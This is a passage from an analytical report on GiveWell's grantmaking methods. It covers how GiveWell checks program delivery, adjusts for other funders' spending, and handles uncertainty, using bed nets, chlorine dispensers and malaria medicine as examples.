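GiveWell had earlier used the indirect method to estimate deaths, and the meta-analysis changed its mind about water. In January 2022 it recommended up to $64.7 million for Evidence Action's dispensers in Kenya, Uganda and Malawi, including $15.9 million to be released only if GiveWell withdrew its support. By 2025 it had directed around $120 million to water programs, including $39 million to help expand in-line chlorination in India.

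In its September 2025 *Lookback* on the dispenser grant, GiveWell estimated the reduction in young children's deaths at about 6 percent, with a middle range of 3 to 10 percent. Across that range, the program's cost-effectiveness runs from about 4 to 6 times the benchmark. It varies less than the reduction in deaths does, presumably because the model also counts medical savings and higher earnings later in life. GiveWell has since declined to renew the program in Malawi and Uganda because far fewer people were using the dispensers than it had believed, not because of new evidence about deaths. It still funds chlorination elsewhere, and in November 2025 it estimated that a new set of pilot programs would avert more than 2,000 deaths. That estimate still depends on the disputed effect of chlorination on deaths.

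A trial large enough to measure the effect on deaths would do more to settle the question than another way of combining the existing evidence. In January 2023 GiveWell gave $1.8 million to the Development Innovation Lab, Kremer's research group at the University of Chicago, to prepare one. GiveWell's *RCT of Water Quality Interventions* estimates that a $10 million trial would be worth 12 times the benchmark through better funding decisions alone. By then GiveWell had lowered its pooled estimate from 14 to 12 percent, but its staff thought there was a 55 percent chance that the trial would find an effect between 12 percent and the meta-analysis's 25 to 30 percent. Their forecast therefore implied that the estimate in the model was more likely to be too low than too high.

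The trial has not happened. GiveWell added $896,000 in January 2024 to finish the preparations, but no proposal followed, mainly because too few additional families in the treatment groups chlorinated their water. The difference in use between the groups affects how large the trial must be. If chlorine prevents 12 percent of deaths among those who drink treated water, and the program raises the share who do by 50 percentage points, deaths in the whole group fall by 6 percent. If it raises the share by only 25 points, deaths fall by 3 percent, and the trial needs roughly four times as many children to detect the change.

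In May 2025 GiveWell tried again, granting $2.1 million to a team led by Amy Pickering at the University of California, Berkeley. According to GiveWell's *University of California, Berkeley — In-Line Chlorination Research (May 2025)*, the team will test in-line devices in 20 Nigerian communities and compare those communities with 20 others. Since the devices need no effort from users, GiveWell hopes for a larger difference between the groups. The pilot is meant to find out whether a full trial is feasible, and is far too small to measure deaths itself. The team is due to submit a draft proposal by January 2027. GiveWell put the chance that it would fund the resulting trial by November 2027 at 60 percent.

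## Checking that programs are delivered

GiveWell takes trial results and death rates from outside researchers, but five other inputs depend on the charity's operations: the number of people a program reaches, its coverage (the share of the intended population that gets the product), how many people use the product, how long it lasts, and the cost per person. A charity can check what it bought from its invoices, but someone has to visit homes to find out whether people use the product, such as by sleeping under bed nets.

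### How use changes the cost of a life

In May 2026 GiveWell made its largest grant so far, $276 million to the Against Malaria Foundation (AMF) for nets in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. GiveWell's *Against Malaria Foundation* (2026) predicts that the grant will avert 67,000 deaths, or one for about every $4,100. It assumes that 87 percent of young children sleep under a net after a campaign, and that about 25 percent would do so without campaigns. The grant can take credit only for the difference, 62 percentage points. If nothing else changes, then

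cost per life = $4,100 × 62 ÷ (percentage using nets − 25)

| Young children using nets after a campaign | Gain | Cost per life saved |
|---|---|---|
| 87% | 62 points | $4,100 |
| 70% | 45 points | $5,600 |
| 60% | 35 points | $7,300 |
| 50% | 25 points | $10,200 |

If net use falls by a fifth, from 87 to 70 percent, the cost of saving a life rises by 38 percent, because the whole drop is subtracted from the increase in use that the program produces. Losing nets before delivery raises the cost less. GiveWell expects 8 percent of the nets to go missing on the way, and if 20 percent did, the cost would rise by 15 percent, to about $4,700. This calculation leaves out the decline in use as nets wear out, which GiveWell's full model includes.

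### A survey of bed nets

AMF buys nets, and national malaria programs and their partners hand them out. AMF then pays separate firms to survey households, typically 9, 18 and 27 months after a campaign. According to GiveWell's *Against Malaria Foundation* (2023), the firms sample about 1.5 percent of the households that registered for nets, in randomly chosen villages across all the districts covered. Interviewers look at the nets, check their labels and grade their condition. They also ask how many nets the household received and how many people slept under each hanging net the night before.

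GiveWell has reviewed results from 19 of the 22 large campaigns that AMF supported between 2017 and 2021. The averages are:

| Months after the campaign | People reported sleeping under a net | Use inferred from AMF nets hanging | Nets in usable condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6–11 | 83% | 68% | 89% |
| 12–17 | 70% | 63% | 82% |
| 18–23 | 69% | 62% | 80% |
| 24–30 | 60% | 56% | 65% |

GiveWell calculates the inferred figure by counting the AMF nets that are hanging and assuming that each covers 1.8 people. This method relies less on families' own reports, which may be too favorable. The first column also includes nets from other sources, which probably explains part of the gap between the two columns.

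AMF has a second interviewer revisit 5 percent of the homes within a week, without seeing the first set of answers. Depending on the survey, the two interviewers recorded the same number of hanging nets in only 44 to 85 percent of homes, which is poor agreement for a simple count. In Malawi and Zambia, interviewers completed only 60 to 65 percent of the interviews they had planned, and the families they failed to find may also be the ones the campaign missed. The sample also excludes households that never registered. The surveys found that families still had more than 90 percent of their nets after two years, while independent studies found about 70 percent. Some of those studies tagged nets at the start and followed the same ones, which GiveWell considers more accurate than asking families to remember.

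GiveWell therefore used little of this data in its model in 2023 and relied mainly on the trials and the independent studies. It used AMF's surveys mainly to help justify cutting the assumed durability of nets in the Democratic Republic of the Congo by 17 percent, a change based partly on a survey in one province. GiveWell also made a rough deduction for its doubts about the monitoring.

AMF says that its surveys from 2022 and 2023 agree better on revisits and show fewer nets surviving. For the 2026 grant, GiveWell combined AMF's data with field studies and estimated that only about 47 percent of nets are in good condition after 18 months. It also used the Demographic and Health Survey, a large national household survey independent of AMF. GiveWell's *The Research behind Our $276 Million Grant for Malaria Nets in DRC* reports that more than 80 percent of infants slept under a net just after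 a campaign, about 50 percent after two years and about 20 percent after three years. In response, GiveWell set aside money to repeat campaigns after 24 months instead of 30 in up to five provinces. The grant also includes $9 million for about 124 more surveys.

### Medicine that nobody sees a child take

Surveyors can see whether a household has a net, but they usually can't find evidence at home of a capsule that a child swallowed months ago. They also can't see caregivers give malaria tablets at home, so they have to rely on what caregivers report. In Burkina Faso, GiveWell is paying for tests of dried blood to find out whether children took those doses. The tests should show how far to trust caregivers' reports, and whether it would be worth paying to get more children to finish the course.

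Surveys in Nigeria found high vitamin A coverage after Helen Keller Intl began supporting campaigns there, but GiveWell had concerns about how the surveyors worked. GiveWell now requires independent checks of 10 percent of households, according to its *Progress on Issues We Identified During Top Charities Red Teaming*. It has also granted $500,000 for an outside organization to measure coverage in northern Nigeria.

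Fortified food raises a similar problem, because sales figures don't show who eats it. GiveWell paid for a household survey in six Indian cities to learn how much of Fortify Health's flour people eat and which family members eat it. It used the results in deciding to renew the program's funding, according to GiveWell's *Investing in Information for Greater Future Impact*.

### Five million users or two million

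The most expensive monitoring error GiveWell has described concerned Evidence Action's chlorine dispensers. About every three months, Evidence Action's own staff visited randomly chosen water points without warning. The local volunteer who looked after the dispenser helped them list the households that used the water point, and the staff picked four at random. In each home, they added a chemical to a sample of drinking water, which turned pink if it contained chlorine, and matched the shade by eye to a color wheel. The results implied that about 5 million people in Malawi and Uganda were using the dispensers.

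In late 2023, a separate study of child deaths in Kenya found much less chlorine in people's water than this monitoring suggested. Evidence Action then sent independent data collectors to about 70 Kenyan villages alongside its own staff, and the independent collectors found use about 60 percent lower. In 2025, GiveWell paid a little over $900,000 for the Development Innovation Lab and Innovations for Poverty Action, a research nonprofit, to run surveys in Malawi and Uganda. They estimated that there were fewer than 2 million users.

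The independent team conducted a census of households and also repeated Evidence Action's procedure with its own interviewers, to learn whether the fault lay in the design or in how staff carried it out. GiveWell's *Looking Back to Give Better* (2026) attributes most of the gap to departures from the written procedure.

Reading the color wheel was one weak point. In the independent survey, about 40 percent of the positive readings were at the faintest shade on the wheel, where the tester's hopes or a red shirt reflected in the water could decide the result. When Evidence Action began requiring photographs of the tests, measured use fell by 20 percentage points. The choice of households was another weak point. In the routine monitoring, 66 percent of households said they used the dispenser, compared with about 30 percent in the independent survey, so staff had probably been visiting households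 that were more likely to use it. Staff kept their lists on paper, so it was hard to check whether they had visited the homes drawn for the sample.

GiveWell found no fraud. Several modest errors in the same direction were enough to cause a large overestimate, because such errors multiply. Four errors that each inflate a figure by 32 percent will together triple it. When GiveWell made the grant in 2022, it estimated the program's cost-effectiveness at seven times the benchmark. Its estimate for a renewal in the two countries was about two times the benchmark. GiveWell had seen the monitoring procedures in 2022, and it now thinks it was a mistake not to have paid for an outside check sooner. The survey cost about 1.4 percent of the $65 million grant.

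### Skipped houses and invented answers

Independent surveyors make mistakes too. In a 2026 blog post, *Pressure-Testing Our Research as GiveWell Grows*, GiveWell describes sending researchers to follow surveyors in Uganda and Nigeria. The surveyors worked long days under time pressure, which made them more likely to skip homes that were hard to reach. Programs are also more likely to miss those homes. Suppose a fifth of families live far from the road, and a campaign reaches 50 percent of them and 90 percent of the rest. True coverage is 82 percent, but a survey that skips the remote families would find 90 percent.

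Interviewers could also fill in the form without visiting the household. GiveWell's new survey guidelines call for GPS tracking and for checks that surveyors visited a random sample of households, and GiveWell is paying for more independent checks of the data. New Incentives, which surveys vaccination coverage with its own interviewers, already reviews GPS records for every survey day to confirm that interviewers reached the assigned area, started in the northwest corner and didn't skip any buildings. Other staff go back to look for missed houses. GPS records can show that an interviewer reached a house, but testing the answers takes a second interview. A charity that checks its own interviewers also still has an interest in the result.

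In July 2026 GiveWell signed three-year contracts with IDinsight and Innovations for Poverty Action to design and oversee surveys in its place, and it expects to spend $6 million to $20 million through them. GiveWell's *Survey Delivery Units* (2026) justifies the upper figure with the dispenser case. Moving $65 million from a program at two times the benchmark to others at six times adds as much value as spending $260 million at the benchmark (65 × 4). That is 13 times the $20 million outlay, so one such discovery would justify all the surveys. This calculation assumes that GiveWell would otherwise have kept funding the weak program at full size, and a discovery that large may not happen every three years. But even a quarter of the gain would make the $20 million about three times as cost-effective as the benchmark, before counting anything the other surveys found.

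GiveWell hired a Congolese research group, Marakuja, to interview officials, religious leaders and mothers in five provinces about net campaigns, and asked it to look for problems. People described nets twisted into ropes to hold log rafts together, and families who got extra nets because their daughter was dating the distributor. These interviews show how campaigns go wrong but not how often, and GiveWell's researchers said that a report based on them alone would have been much more negative.

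### What a net costs, and who pays

GiveWell tries to count everyone's spending, because leaving out other funders would make a program look cheaper than it is. In 2023 it estimated the cost of buying and delivering a net at $4 to $6. On average, the purchase made up 52 percent of that, and distribution and other costs made up 44 percent. Another 5 percent was a rough estimate of governments' in-kind contributions, such as health workers' time. The shares add up to more than 100 percent because of rounding.

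The cost of distribution is the weakest part of this estimate. Other organizations usually pay for it, chiefly the Global Fund, the largest international funder of malaria programs. GiveWell had seen their costs for only a few past campaigns. If distribution actually cost 50 percent more than estimated, the cost of a net would rise by 22 percent, while doubling the government's share would add only 5 percent. Outsiders cannot check the calculation because GiveWell lacks permission to publish some of the prices it used.

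GiveWell checks the costs that charities report against other sources. For example, it has compared AMF's figures with the Global Fund's and with a costing study by Malaria Consortium. When a charity's data give an implausibly low cost for vitamin A in one country, GiveWell uses an average across countries instead. For newer programs, it often compares its assumptions with the costs of its Top Charities, for which it has more data. These comparisons should reveal a missing expense or a misplaced decimal point. But they also pull unusual figures toward the average, which is a mistake when a program really is unusually cheap.

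### Predictions compared with results

When GiveWell first funded New Incentives, which offers cash incentives for vaccination in Nigeria, it expected to pay about $40 for each child enrolled, including children whose parents would have had them vaccinated anyway. The actual cost was about $20. GiveWell learned this from a lookback, a later comparison of a grant's results with what it had predicted. GiveWell's *What We've Learned from Our First Lookbacks* (2025) covers this grant and one to Helen Keller Intl for vitamin A in five Nigerian states.

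| | New Incentives | Helen Keller Intl |
|---|---|---|
| Spending reviewed | $17 million | $5.5 million |
| Multiple of the benchmark, predicted | 11 | 24 |
| Multiple of the benchmark, revised | 25 | 2 to 11, depending on the state |
| Deaths averted, predicted | 4,300 | 2,200 |
| Deaths averted, revised | 7,900 | 450 |

GiveWell attributed New Incentives' lower cost to the program's growth, its efforts to save money, and the fall of the Nigerian currency, but had not worked out how much each contributed. The first grant was close to the funding bar, and Cohen now thinks turning it down would have been a mistake.

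The estimate for Helen Keller Intl's vitamin A campaigns fell sharply, for reasons that had little to do with delivery. New data suggested that fewer Nigerian children were deficient in vitamin A than GiveWell had assumed, and that more of them would have received supplements without the campaigns. GiveWell remains very unsure of the new figure because the data on deficiency are poor.

Because of the two lookbacks, GiveWell is now more cautious about acting on estimates for single states, which rest on noisy data, and it talks to more local officials before making a grant. It also plans to ask charities how they would withdraw from an area. Helen Keller Intl had left two states soon after starting, when GiveWell's estimates for those states dropped below the bar. Coverage there later declined, perhaps partly because nobody had planned the handover.

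### Deliveries and deaths

GiveWell estimated that New Incentives averted 7,900 deaths. It got this figure by rerunning its model with the new costs and its updated research, not by counting deaths. Monitoring can show that a child enrolled and came back for later vaccines, but without a comparison group it cannot show that the child would otherwise have died. The estimate of the program's effect on deaths still comes from older studies.

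GiveWell has tried to estimate the effect of net campaigns on deaths in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, where provinces hold the campaigns at different times. It used the national household survey to compare children born in the year after a campaign with children born just before it, in rural areas with a lot of malaria. GiveWell's *Footnotes for “Our Largest Grant To Date”* reports that under-five mortality was 1.3 percentage points lower among the later-born children, a relative fall of 16 percent. The 95 percent interval runs from 2.8 points lower to 0.3 points higher, so it includes the possibility of no effect.

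The central result fits the model well. GiveWell predicts 28 percent fewer malaria deaths in the first year after a campaign. Malaria may contribute to as many as half of young children's deaths in these areas, so the model implies that their deaths from all causes would fall by at most about 14 percent. But in April 2026 GiveWell's researchers had reported a fall of 27 percent, about twice that maximum, from a different statistical analysis of the same survey. GiveWell has hired an independent researcher to repeat the work. Repeating it with new data will be harder because countries typically run such surveys only every five years.

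## Allowing for what other funders would do

The $276 million grant to AMF for the Democratic Republic of the Congo will buy 92 million nets, which works out to $3 each. But GiveWell expects the grant to increase the number of nets distributed by only 46 million, so it estimates the cost at about $6 per additional net. Without the grant, the Global Fund would have spent about $115 million buying and delivering nets. With the grant, it can leave the buying to AMF and spend the $115 million on delivery.

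A grant can draw money or effort from others into a program, which is called leverage, or displace money that others would have spent on the same program, which is called funging (from "fungible"). In the Congolese case, the displaced money stays in the net campaigns and pays for delivery. In other cases, displaced money often goes elsewhere, and GiveWell has to guess where.

### Why a funder's own dollars mislead

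Charities have long used leverage as a selling point. GiveWell's *Leverage in charity* (2011) describes two examples. The Schistosomiasis Control Initiative, which treats children for parasitic worms, had received free drugs from another charity, so it told GiveWell that each dollar donated for delivery bought more than a dollar's worth of treatment. AMF did the opposite, paying for nets and leaving the cost of delivery to its partners, so each side got the other's contribution for free.

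Suppose a campaign to distribute bed nets costs $10 million and saves 2,000 lives. One funder buys the nets for $5 million, and another pays $5 million to deliver them. If each counts only its own money, each reports saving 2,000 lives at $2,500 apiece. Together they report saving 4,000 lives, twice the actual number. A single funder paying for the same campaign would report $5,000 per life, making it look twice as expensive. GiveWell imagined an extreme case in which a charity asks 50 million people for $1 each, on the condition that all of them give. Every donor could then claim leverage of 50 million to one.

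### How GiveWell's method changed

At first GiveWell avoided the problem by counting all costs equally, no matter who paid them. It valued donated drugs at their market price, and for one charity that improved vaccine delivery it included what governments spent on delivering the vaccines. This method was simple and hard to manipulate. In 2014 GiveWell began making exceptions. For instance, it halved the cost of the time teachers spent handing out deworming pills, because it thought they would otherwise have done something less useful. By the end of 2016 the model had a handful of these adjustments, some included in the cost per treatment, where readers could hardly find them.

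For its late-2017 recommendations, GiveWell replaced these by explicitly estimating what governments and other donors would have done in each charity's case. A 2018 GiveWell post explains the change with an imaginary charity that spends $5,000 on magic pills. This causes the government to spend another $5,000 distributing them, and the pills save 1,000 lives. The government would otherwise have used its $5,000 to save 250 lives. The table gives GiveWell's three successive methods, with the charity's own dollars added in the first row for comparison.

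| Method | Cost counted | Lives counted | Cost per life |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charity's own dollars only | $5,000 | 1,000 | $5.00 |
| All costs alike (2011) | $10,000 | 1,000 | $10.00 |
| Government's costs at half (2014–2016) | $7,500 | 1,000 | $7.50 |
| Charity's costs, less the lives the government would have saved anyway (from 2017) | $5,000 | 750 | $6.67 |

The last method estimates what the charity's decision changed, which is what a donor choosing where to give needs to know. The older method counts all costs alike, which is correct only when other people's money would have done just as much good without the program. For example, if the government's money would have saved 500 lives elsewhere at the same $10 each, the charity's $5,000 would have added only 500 more, also at $10 each.

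The change mattered most for deworming, where governments and drug companies bear much of the cost. They paid about 60 percent of the cost of the Schistosomiasis Control Initiative's programs, and the new method doubled that charity's estimated cost-effectiveness compared with counting all costs alike. It multiplied AMF's estimate by 0.8, because GiveWell thought other funders would have paid for some of AMF's campaigns.

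### The formula

Suppose that a program does V units of good per dollar. With probability p, another funder would have paid for it anyway, and that funder's freed money does W units of good per dollar elsewhere. The grant is then worth

(1 − p)V + pW

Suppose, using invented numbers, that V is 18 times the benchmark, p is 0.4 and W is 5 times the benchmark. The grant is then worth 0.6 × 18 + 0.4 × 5, or 12.8 times the benchmark. The program is still worth 18, but there is a 40 percent chance that the grant just frees the other funder's money for something else.

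The same expression can be written as V − p(V − W), so each dollar displaced reduces the grant's value by V − W. Each dollar that a grant draws in adds V − W, where W is now the good that dollar would have done elsewhere. A grant that attracts L dollars for each of its own is therefore worth V + L(V − W) per dollar. In the magic pill example, V is 0.1 lives per dollar, L is 1 and W is 0.05, which gives 0.15 lives per dollar, or $6.67 per life again.

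Oddly, allowing for money the grant draws in slightly lowered the cost-effectiveness estimate for Burkina Faso. GiveWell's cost per course already excludes what governments contribute in kind, so presumably the adjustment only subtracts the good those contributions would have done elsewhere.

For example, GiveWell put p at 20 percent for the nets it funded in Nigeria in December 2024. It estimated that the Global Fund's average program was about five times as cost-effective as the benchmark, and that the nets were about 17.6 times as cost-effective before the deduction. The formula gives a deduction of 0.2 × (1 − 5 ÷ 17.6), or about 14 percent, close to the 15 percent that GiveWell used.

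### Where the displaced money goes

Differences in p can matter more than differences in malaria. GiveWell's *The fungibility question* (2024) compares malaria medicine in Sokoto, a Nigerian state, with the same program in Togo. The likely alternative funders were the Global Fund and the President's Malaria Initiative (PMI), a US government program. GiveWell assumed that displaced Global Fund money does about 14 percent as much good as the medicine. Applying that figure to both places gives the middle rows of this table.

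| | Sokoto | Togo |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the Global Fund or PMI would pay | 20% | 65% |
| Implied deduction | 17% | 56% |
| Implied multiple of the benchmark before the deduction | about 36 | about 25 |
| GiveWell's multiple after all adjustments | 30 | 11 |

Before the deduction, Sokoto looks about 1.5 times as cost-effective as Togo. After it, the ratio is 2.7.

The value of W depends on whose money the grant displaces. In 2024 GiveWell assumed that money displaced from the Global Fund would do about 4.5 times as much good as the benchmark, based on how the Global Fund had reallocated unused money. For Gavi, the international vaccine fund, it assumed about 2 times. It thought government spending did only about 5 percent as much good as malaria medicine. Displacing the Global Fund's money is therefore less of a loss than displacing a government's, and a grant can still be worthwhile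 when p is high. abrahamrowe (2025) argues in *The overall cost-effectiveness of an intervention often matters less than the counterfactual* that, for organizations that influence other people's giving, what the money would otherwise have done often matters more than how good the recommended program is.

W is hard to estimate, though. A well-run funder would spend freed money on the best program it had left out, but funders have other aims too. Teryn Maddox, GiveWell's director of research, pointed out on a GiveWell podcast in December 2025 that for each young child who died of malaria, Thailand received about 20 times as much US malaria funding as Nigeria. If freed American money goes to places like Thailand, W could be well below 5. In the invented example above, lowering W from 5 to 0 reduces the grant's value from 12.8 to 10.8.

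### How GiveWell chooses the probabilities

For the December 2024 grant, which covered four countries, GiveWell's staff looked at how the Global Fund and PMI had changed their spending since AMF began working in each. They spoke with officials at both funders and with national malaria programs. They also checked the Global Fund's list of worthwhile requests it has not funded, since it sometimes pays for these later with money left over from other grants.

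| Country | Chance of displacing others | Main considerations |
|---|---|---|
| Chad | 25% | A $22.5 million request for nets was on the Global Fund's list, but PMI did not fund nets there |
| DR Congo | 15% | Large gaps remained, and people GiveWell spoke to doubted that more money would come |
| Nigeria | 20% | Net coverage was low for so much malaria, partly because both funders cap what one country can get |
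| Zambia | 25% | A $15.9 million request was on the list, and both funders knew GiveWell might pay |

What other funders have done in the past is some guide to what they would do. They had picked up some of the campaigns that AMF considered and did not fund, and in 2018 GiveWell put the chance that the next net campaign would go unfunded without AMF at only about 40 percent. For malaria medicine the figure was about 70 percent, because fewer funders were interested. Other funders are also more likely to support a better program, which lowers the estimated value of GiveWell's grant. GiveWell (2025) saw a moderately high risk that its funding for malaria medicine in Nampula, Mozambique, would displace the Global Fund's, because Nampula was the country's highest-priority province for the medicine and so the most likely to get money anyway.

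None of this produces a statistical confidence interval. In a trial, researchers can use the variation among many participants to estimate how far chance could have moved the result. Here there is one campaign and one decision by the Global Fund, and once GiveWell has paid, nobody finds out what that decision would have been. When a reader asked why GiveWell used 20 percent for Sokoto and not 1 or 80, a staff member replied that the figures are "necessarily subjective guesses". GiveWell does publish ranges for the deduction, such as 3 to 26 percent for the Nigerian nets, but these are also judgments. For Zambia, it thought p could plausibly be anywhere from 0 to 50 percent. In the example with V at 18 and W at 5, the grant would be 18 times as cost-effective as the benchmark if p were 0, and 11.5 times if p were 50 percent.

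GiveWell has occasionally gone back to programs it turned down to see whether someone else paid for them. This is the closest thing to a test of what other funders would do, and GiveWell hopes to do more of it. But other funders may also find the rejected programs less attractive, in which case the results would make displacement look rarer than it is.

A single probability can also be a poor description of what would happen without a grant. In Nigeria, GiveWell believed that if money ran short, PMI would still run campaigns in all ten states it supported, but every 48 to 55 months instead of every 40. The grant therefore paid for earlier nets rather than nets for people who would never have had any, and GiveWell was unsure how to model that. The two funders of the 2026 Congolese grant describe what would have happened without it differently. GiveWell expected about 16 of the country's 26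 provinces to go without a campaign, while Coefficient Giving (2026) says that 10 would have been unfunded.

### Room for more funding

Each cost-effectiveness estimate applies to a particular sum. A program's room for more funding is how much more money it can use at roughly the estimated effectiveness, and this runs out as donors fund the best opportunities. On its page about impact estimates, GiveWell describes an example in which AMF could spend $1 million on nets where malaria is worst, saving 200 lives at $5,000 each. Another $2 million would go to areas with less malaria and save 250 lives at $8,000 each. The average is about $6,700 per life, but someone who gives after AMF has raised the first $1 million saves lives at $8,000 each.

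To estimate room for more funding, GiveWell needs to rank places by need and forecast what everyone else will pay for. GiveWell explains that the Global Fund limits any one country to 10 percent of its malaria money, so a gap was bound to remain in the DR Congo, which has about 11 percent of the world's malaria deaths and few other large funders. The $276 million grant fills nearly all of that gap, leaving out about a third of Kinshasa and half of Nord Kivu, where malaria is less common. GiveWell's estimate of 16 times the benchmark is therefore a poor guide to what another $100 million for Congolese nets would achieve.

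That does not make AMF "full", as Lewars (2026) points out in *givewell just announced the biggest grant in its history*. Lewars, who advises large donors, suggests considering how cost-effective the next project would be. AMF's work in the DR Congo is now funded down to about 16 times the benchmark, and its next project elsewhere might be at 12 times, which is still twice GiveWell's funding bar.

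GiveWell's own donors displace one another too. Suppose GiveWell has $15 million to direct, a vitamin A program needs $5 million, and a less cost-effective net program needs $20 million. If a donor gives $50 directly to the vitamin A program, GiveWell can give it $50 less and send that money to the net program. A grant can also displace a charity's own money. When GiveWell made the December 2024 grant, AMF had about $20 million in unallocated funds, which GiveWell expected to go to other campaigns.

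### After the 2025 aid cuts

In January 2025 the US government froze its foreign aid, and it later ended many programs. That left fewer funders to displace, which would tend to push p toward zero. GiveWell's grants for nets in Ituri, a province of the DR Congo, show how much difference the cuts made in one case.

In December 2024, GiveWell agreed to buy 4.4 million nets for Ituri on condition that someone paid to deliver them, and it thought the Global Fund might. But the United States is the Global Fund's largest donor, and after the cuts the Global Fund reduced its malaria budget for the DR Congo by $35 million, or 12 percent. Its staff told GiveWell in July 2025 that they would probably have to cancel campaigns in two provinces they had planned to cover, so they were unlikely to pay for Ituri, which they had never promised to fund. The next month, GiveWell recommended $9.6 million for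 delivery and lowered its estimate of the chance that someone else would pay from 15 to 5 percent.

By the formula, that revision raises the estimate by about 8 percent. GiveWell's figure for Ituri still fell, from 19 times the benchmark to 16, partly because staff now expected insecurity to cause more losses and fewer people to use the nets. The cuts could not raise the estimate much where p was already low. They also make W less certain, because a funder short of money leaves better programs unfunded, so a dollar freed for it does more good than before. In February 2026 the Global Fund told GiveWell that it might be able to keep its original Congolese commitments after all. Those commitments did not include Ituri, but the news shows how quickly the basis for a 5 percent estimate can change.

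In Cameroon GiveWell tried to avoid forecasting what other funders would do. The freeze had stopped American money for a malaria medicine campaign due to start in June 2025. GiveWell's *Jhpiego* describes an offer to pay the health organization of that name month by month. Jhpiego had to confirm before each payment that no other money was available, and to return any unspent money if American funding resumed. GiveWell therefore set the deduction for funging at zero. When the United States resumed funding in September, GiveWell had paid out $1.8 million of the campaign's $3.6 million budget.

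This arrangement is better than guessing what the other funder will do, because GiveWell keeps its money if the other funder pays. But it doesn't help if American officials take longer to resume funding because someone else is paying. GiveWell thought this unlikely because it had heard that officials were deciding mainly based on where their partners could still operate, but it acknowledged that covering one gap might suggest that philanthropy would cover others. According to GiveWell's *Short-Term SMC Campaign Gaps in Guinea, Mali, Cameroon, Côte d'Ivoire, Togo*, GiveWell had also paid for preparations in five other countries, and American funding resumed in all five before the campaigns began.

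Those five cases fit what happened more widely. By December 2025, Maddox said, most American funding for lifesaving health programs had returned, and officials had protected much of what GiveWell would have chosen, at least for malaria. Funders that cut sensibly start with their weakest programs, so the strong programs GiveWell looks for are the last to need a new donor. Of the $418 million in grants that GiveWell approved in its 2025 grantmaking year, about $53 million was in direct response to the cuts. That includes a guarantee of about $12 million for malaria prevention, which GiveWell would pay only if promised American money did not arrive, and $72,000 for professional forecasters to predict future levels of US health aid.

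### When every funder makes the same calculation

Counterfactual estimates from different funders can't be added together, because they may count the same benefit more than once. If one funder pays for a campaign's nets and another pays for delivery, and the campaign would collapse without either, each can truthfully say that nobody would have been protected without its grant. Subtracting what the other funder's money would have done elsewhere reduces the overlap but doesn't remove it. The Congolese grant is easy to count twice, since GiveWell and Coefficient Giving each announced the full $276 million as its largest grant ever, with the same figure of 67,000 deaths averted.

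The defense is that the estimates are for making decisions. Each funder needs to know what will change if it makes a grant, regardless of who else takes credit. This reasoning is sound for one decision at a time, but it doesn't justify adding up the results. For nets, GiveWell also partly returns to its 2011 method by counting everyone's spending, because it reasons that AMF in effect trades nets for other funders' delivery money. The two Ituri grants, one for nets and one for delivery, therefore don't each get credit for the whole campaign.

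Strategic behavior is harder to deal with. A funder willing to pay for a whole program can offer to pay for only part of it, using the promise of leverage to attract another donor. In 2011 GiveWell warned that the higher the claimed leverage, the more likely it is that the other funder is leveraging the donor. If $1 appears to bring in $9, the other funder wants the program enough to pay 90 percent of its cost, and might well have paid the rest. GiveWell knew of no reliable way to tell who was influencing whom.

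Caution can also leave a good program unfunded. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that two funders both value a program at 12 times the benchmark. Each sees a 70 percent chance that the other would pay without its help, in which case its grant would only free the other's money for uses worth 3 times the benchmark. Each therefore values its own grant at 0.3 × 12 + 0.7 × 3, or 5.7. If both require at least 6, both decline, and a program at twice the bar gets nothing. The obvious remedy is to talk to the other funder, which GiveWell does routinely. But the conversation can change the probability that the other funder pays. GiveWell suspected this in Zambia, where the other funders knew it was considering a grant and might have planned around it.

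GiveWell's models mostly leave out the longer-term version of this problem. The Global Fund considers how much other donors are expected to give when it divides its budget among countries, so a grant made today may reduce what a country receives in the next three-year round. GiveWell speculates that its past grants slightly lowered PMI's spending in Nigeria. In 2024 it said that its estimates for nets did not explicitly consider such effects. At least in 2018, they also omitted the opposite effect, in which governments sometimes take over a program once a charity has shown that it works. The DR Congo will be a large test of which effect is stronger, because GiveWell and its co-funder will provide about two-thirds of the money for nets there from 2027 to 2029, up from 36 percent in the previous round.

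## Single best guesses or full ranges of uncertainty

For malaria nets in Zambia, GiveWell thought the chance of displacing another funder could be anything from 0 to 50 percent, and it entered 25 percent in its model. For most inputs, staff likewise consider a range of values and enter one number, called a point estimate. The spreadsheet combines these estimates into a single multiple of the benchmark.

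A Monte Carlo simulation uses a range of values for each input instead of a single best guess. An analyst specifies how likely each value is. A computer then draws one value at random for every input, calculates the result, and repeats this thousands of times. GiveWell usually describes its uncertainty by the middle half of the results, from the 25th to the 75th percentile.

### Why ranges widen when inputs multiply

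Suppose, with invented numbers, that a result is the product of four independent inputs. Each input has a median of 1 and a 50% chance of falling between 0.75 and 1.33, and is as likely to be below 0.5 as above 2. The product then has a 50% chance of falling between about 0.56 and 1.78.

This range is much wider than the range for any one input. Multiplying the four low values together, and then the four high values, would give an even wider range of 0.32 to 3.16, but four independent inputs are rarely all low or all high at once. If the inputs tended to be wrong in the same direction, perhaps because they all came from one faulty survey, the range would widen toward those extremes.

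The range is also lopsided, because a product of positive numbers cannot fall below zero but has no upper limit. Half of the results are below 1, but a few very high ones pull the average up to about 1.44. A funder that wants to do the most good on average needs that figure, which a spreadsheet of averages would give. A spreadsheet of middle values would give 1 instead. GiveWell accepts that its inputs should in theory be averages, and one reason it gives for thinking in ranges is that staff would then have to check whether the inputs are averages.

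### A net campaign in Uganda

In December 2023, GiveWell illustrated such ranges with a bed net campaign in Uganda. Its best guess was 18 times the benchmark, after a 33 percent deduction for displaced funding. When it simulated all the inputs together, the middle half of the results ran from 7 to 27, so the campaign had a one in four chance of being below 7. The funding bar had been about 10 earlier that year.

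The number of children reached does not fit the other rows of the illustration. At $22 per young child, a $1 million grant reaches about 45,000 children, but GiveWell printed 65,838. It noted that the model was unpublished and that final figures might differ, but did not explain this discrepancy. Its full report on nets, from the same month, gives about 45,000. Using that number with the illustration's other rows produces a multiple of about 17, while using 65,838 produces about 24, so the published multiple of 18 seems to be based on the smaller number.

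The full report puts Uganda at 15.5 times the benchmark. For each uncertain input, GiveWell shows how far that multiple moves if only the one input changes. The main ones are:

| Input | Best guess | Middle half | Resulting multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost per additional child under a net | $22.15 | $19 to $30 | 18 to 11 |
| Years of protection per net | 2.0 | 1.5 to 2.3 | 12 to 18 |
| Yearly malaria death rate without nets | 0.64% | 0.3% to 0.9% | 8 to 21 |
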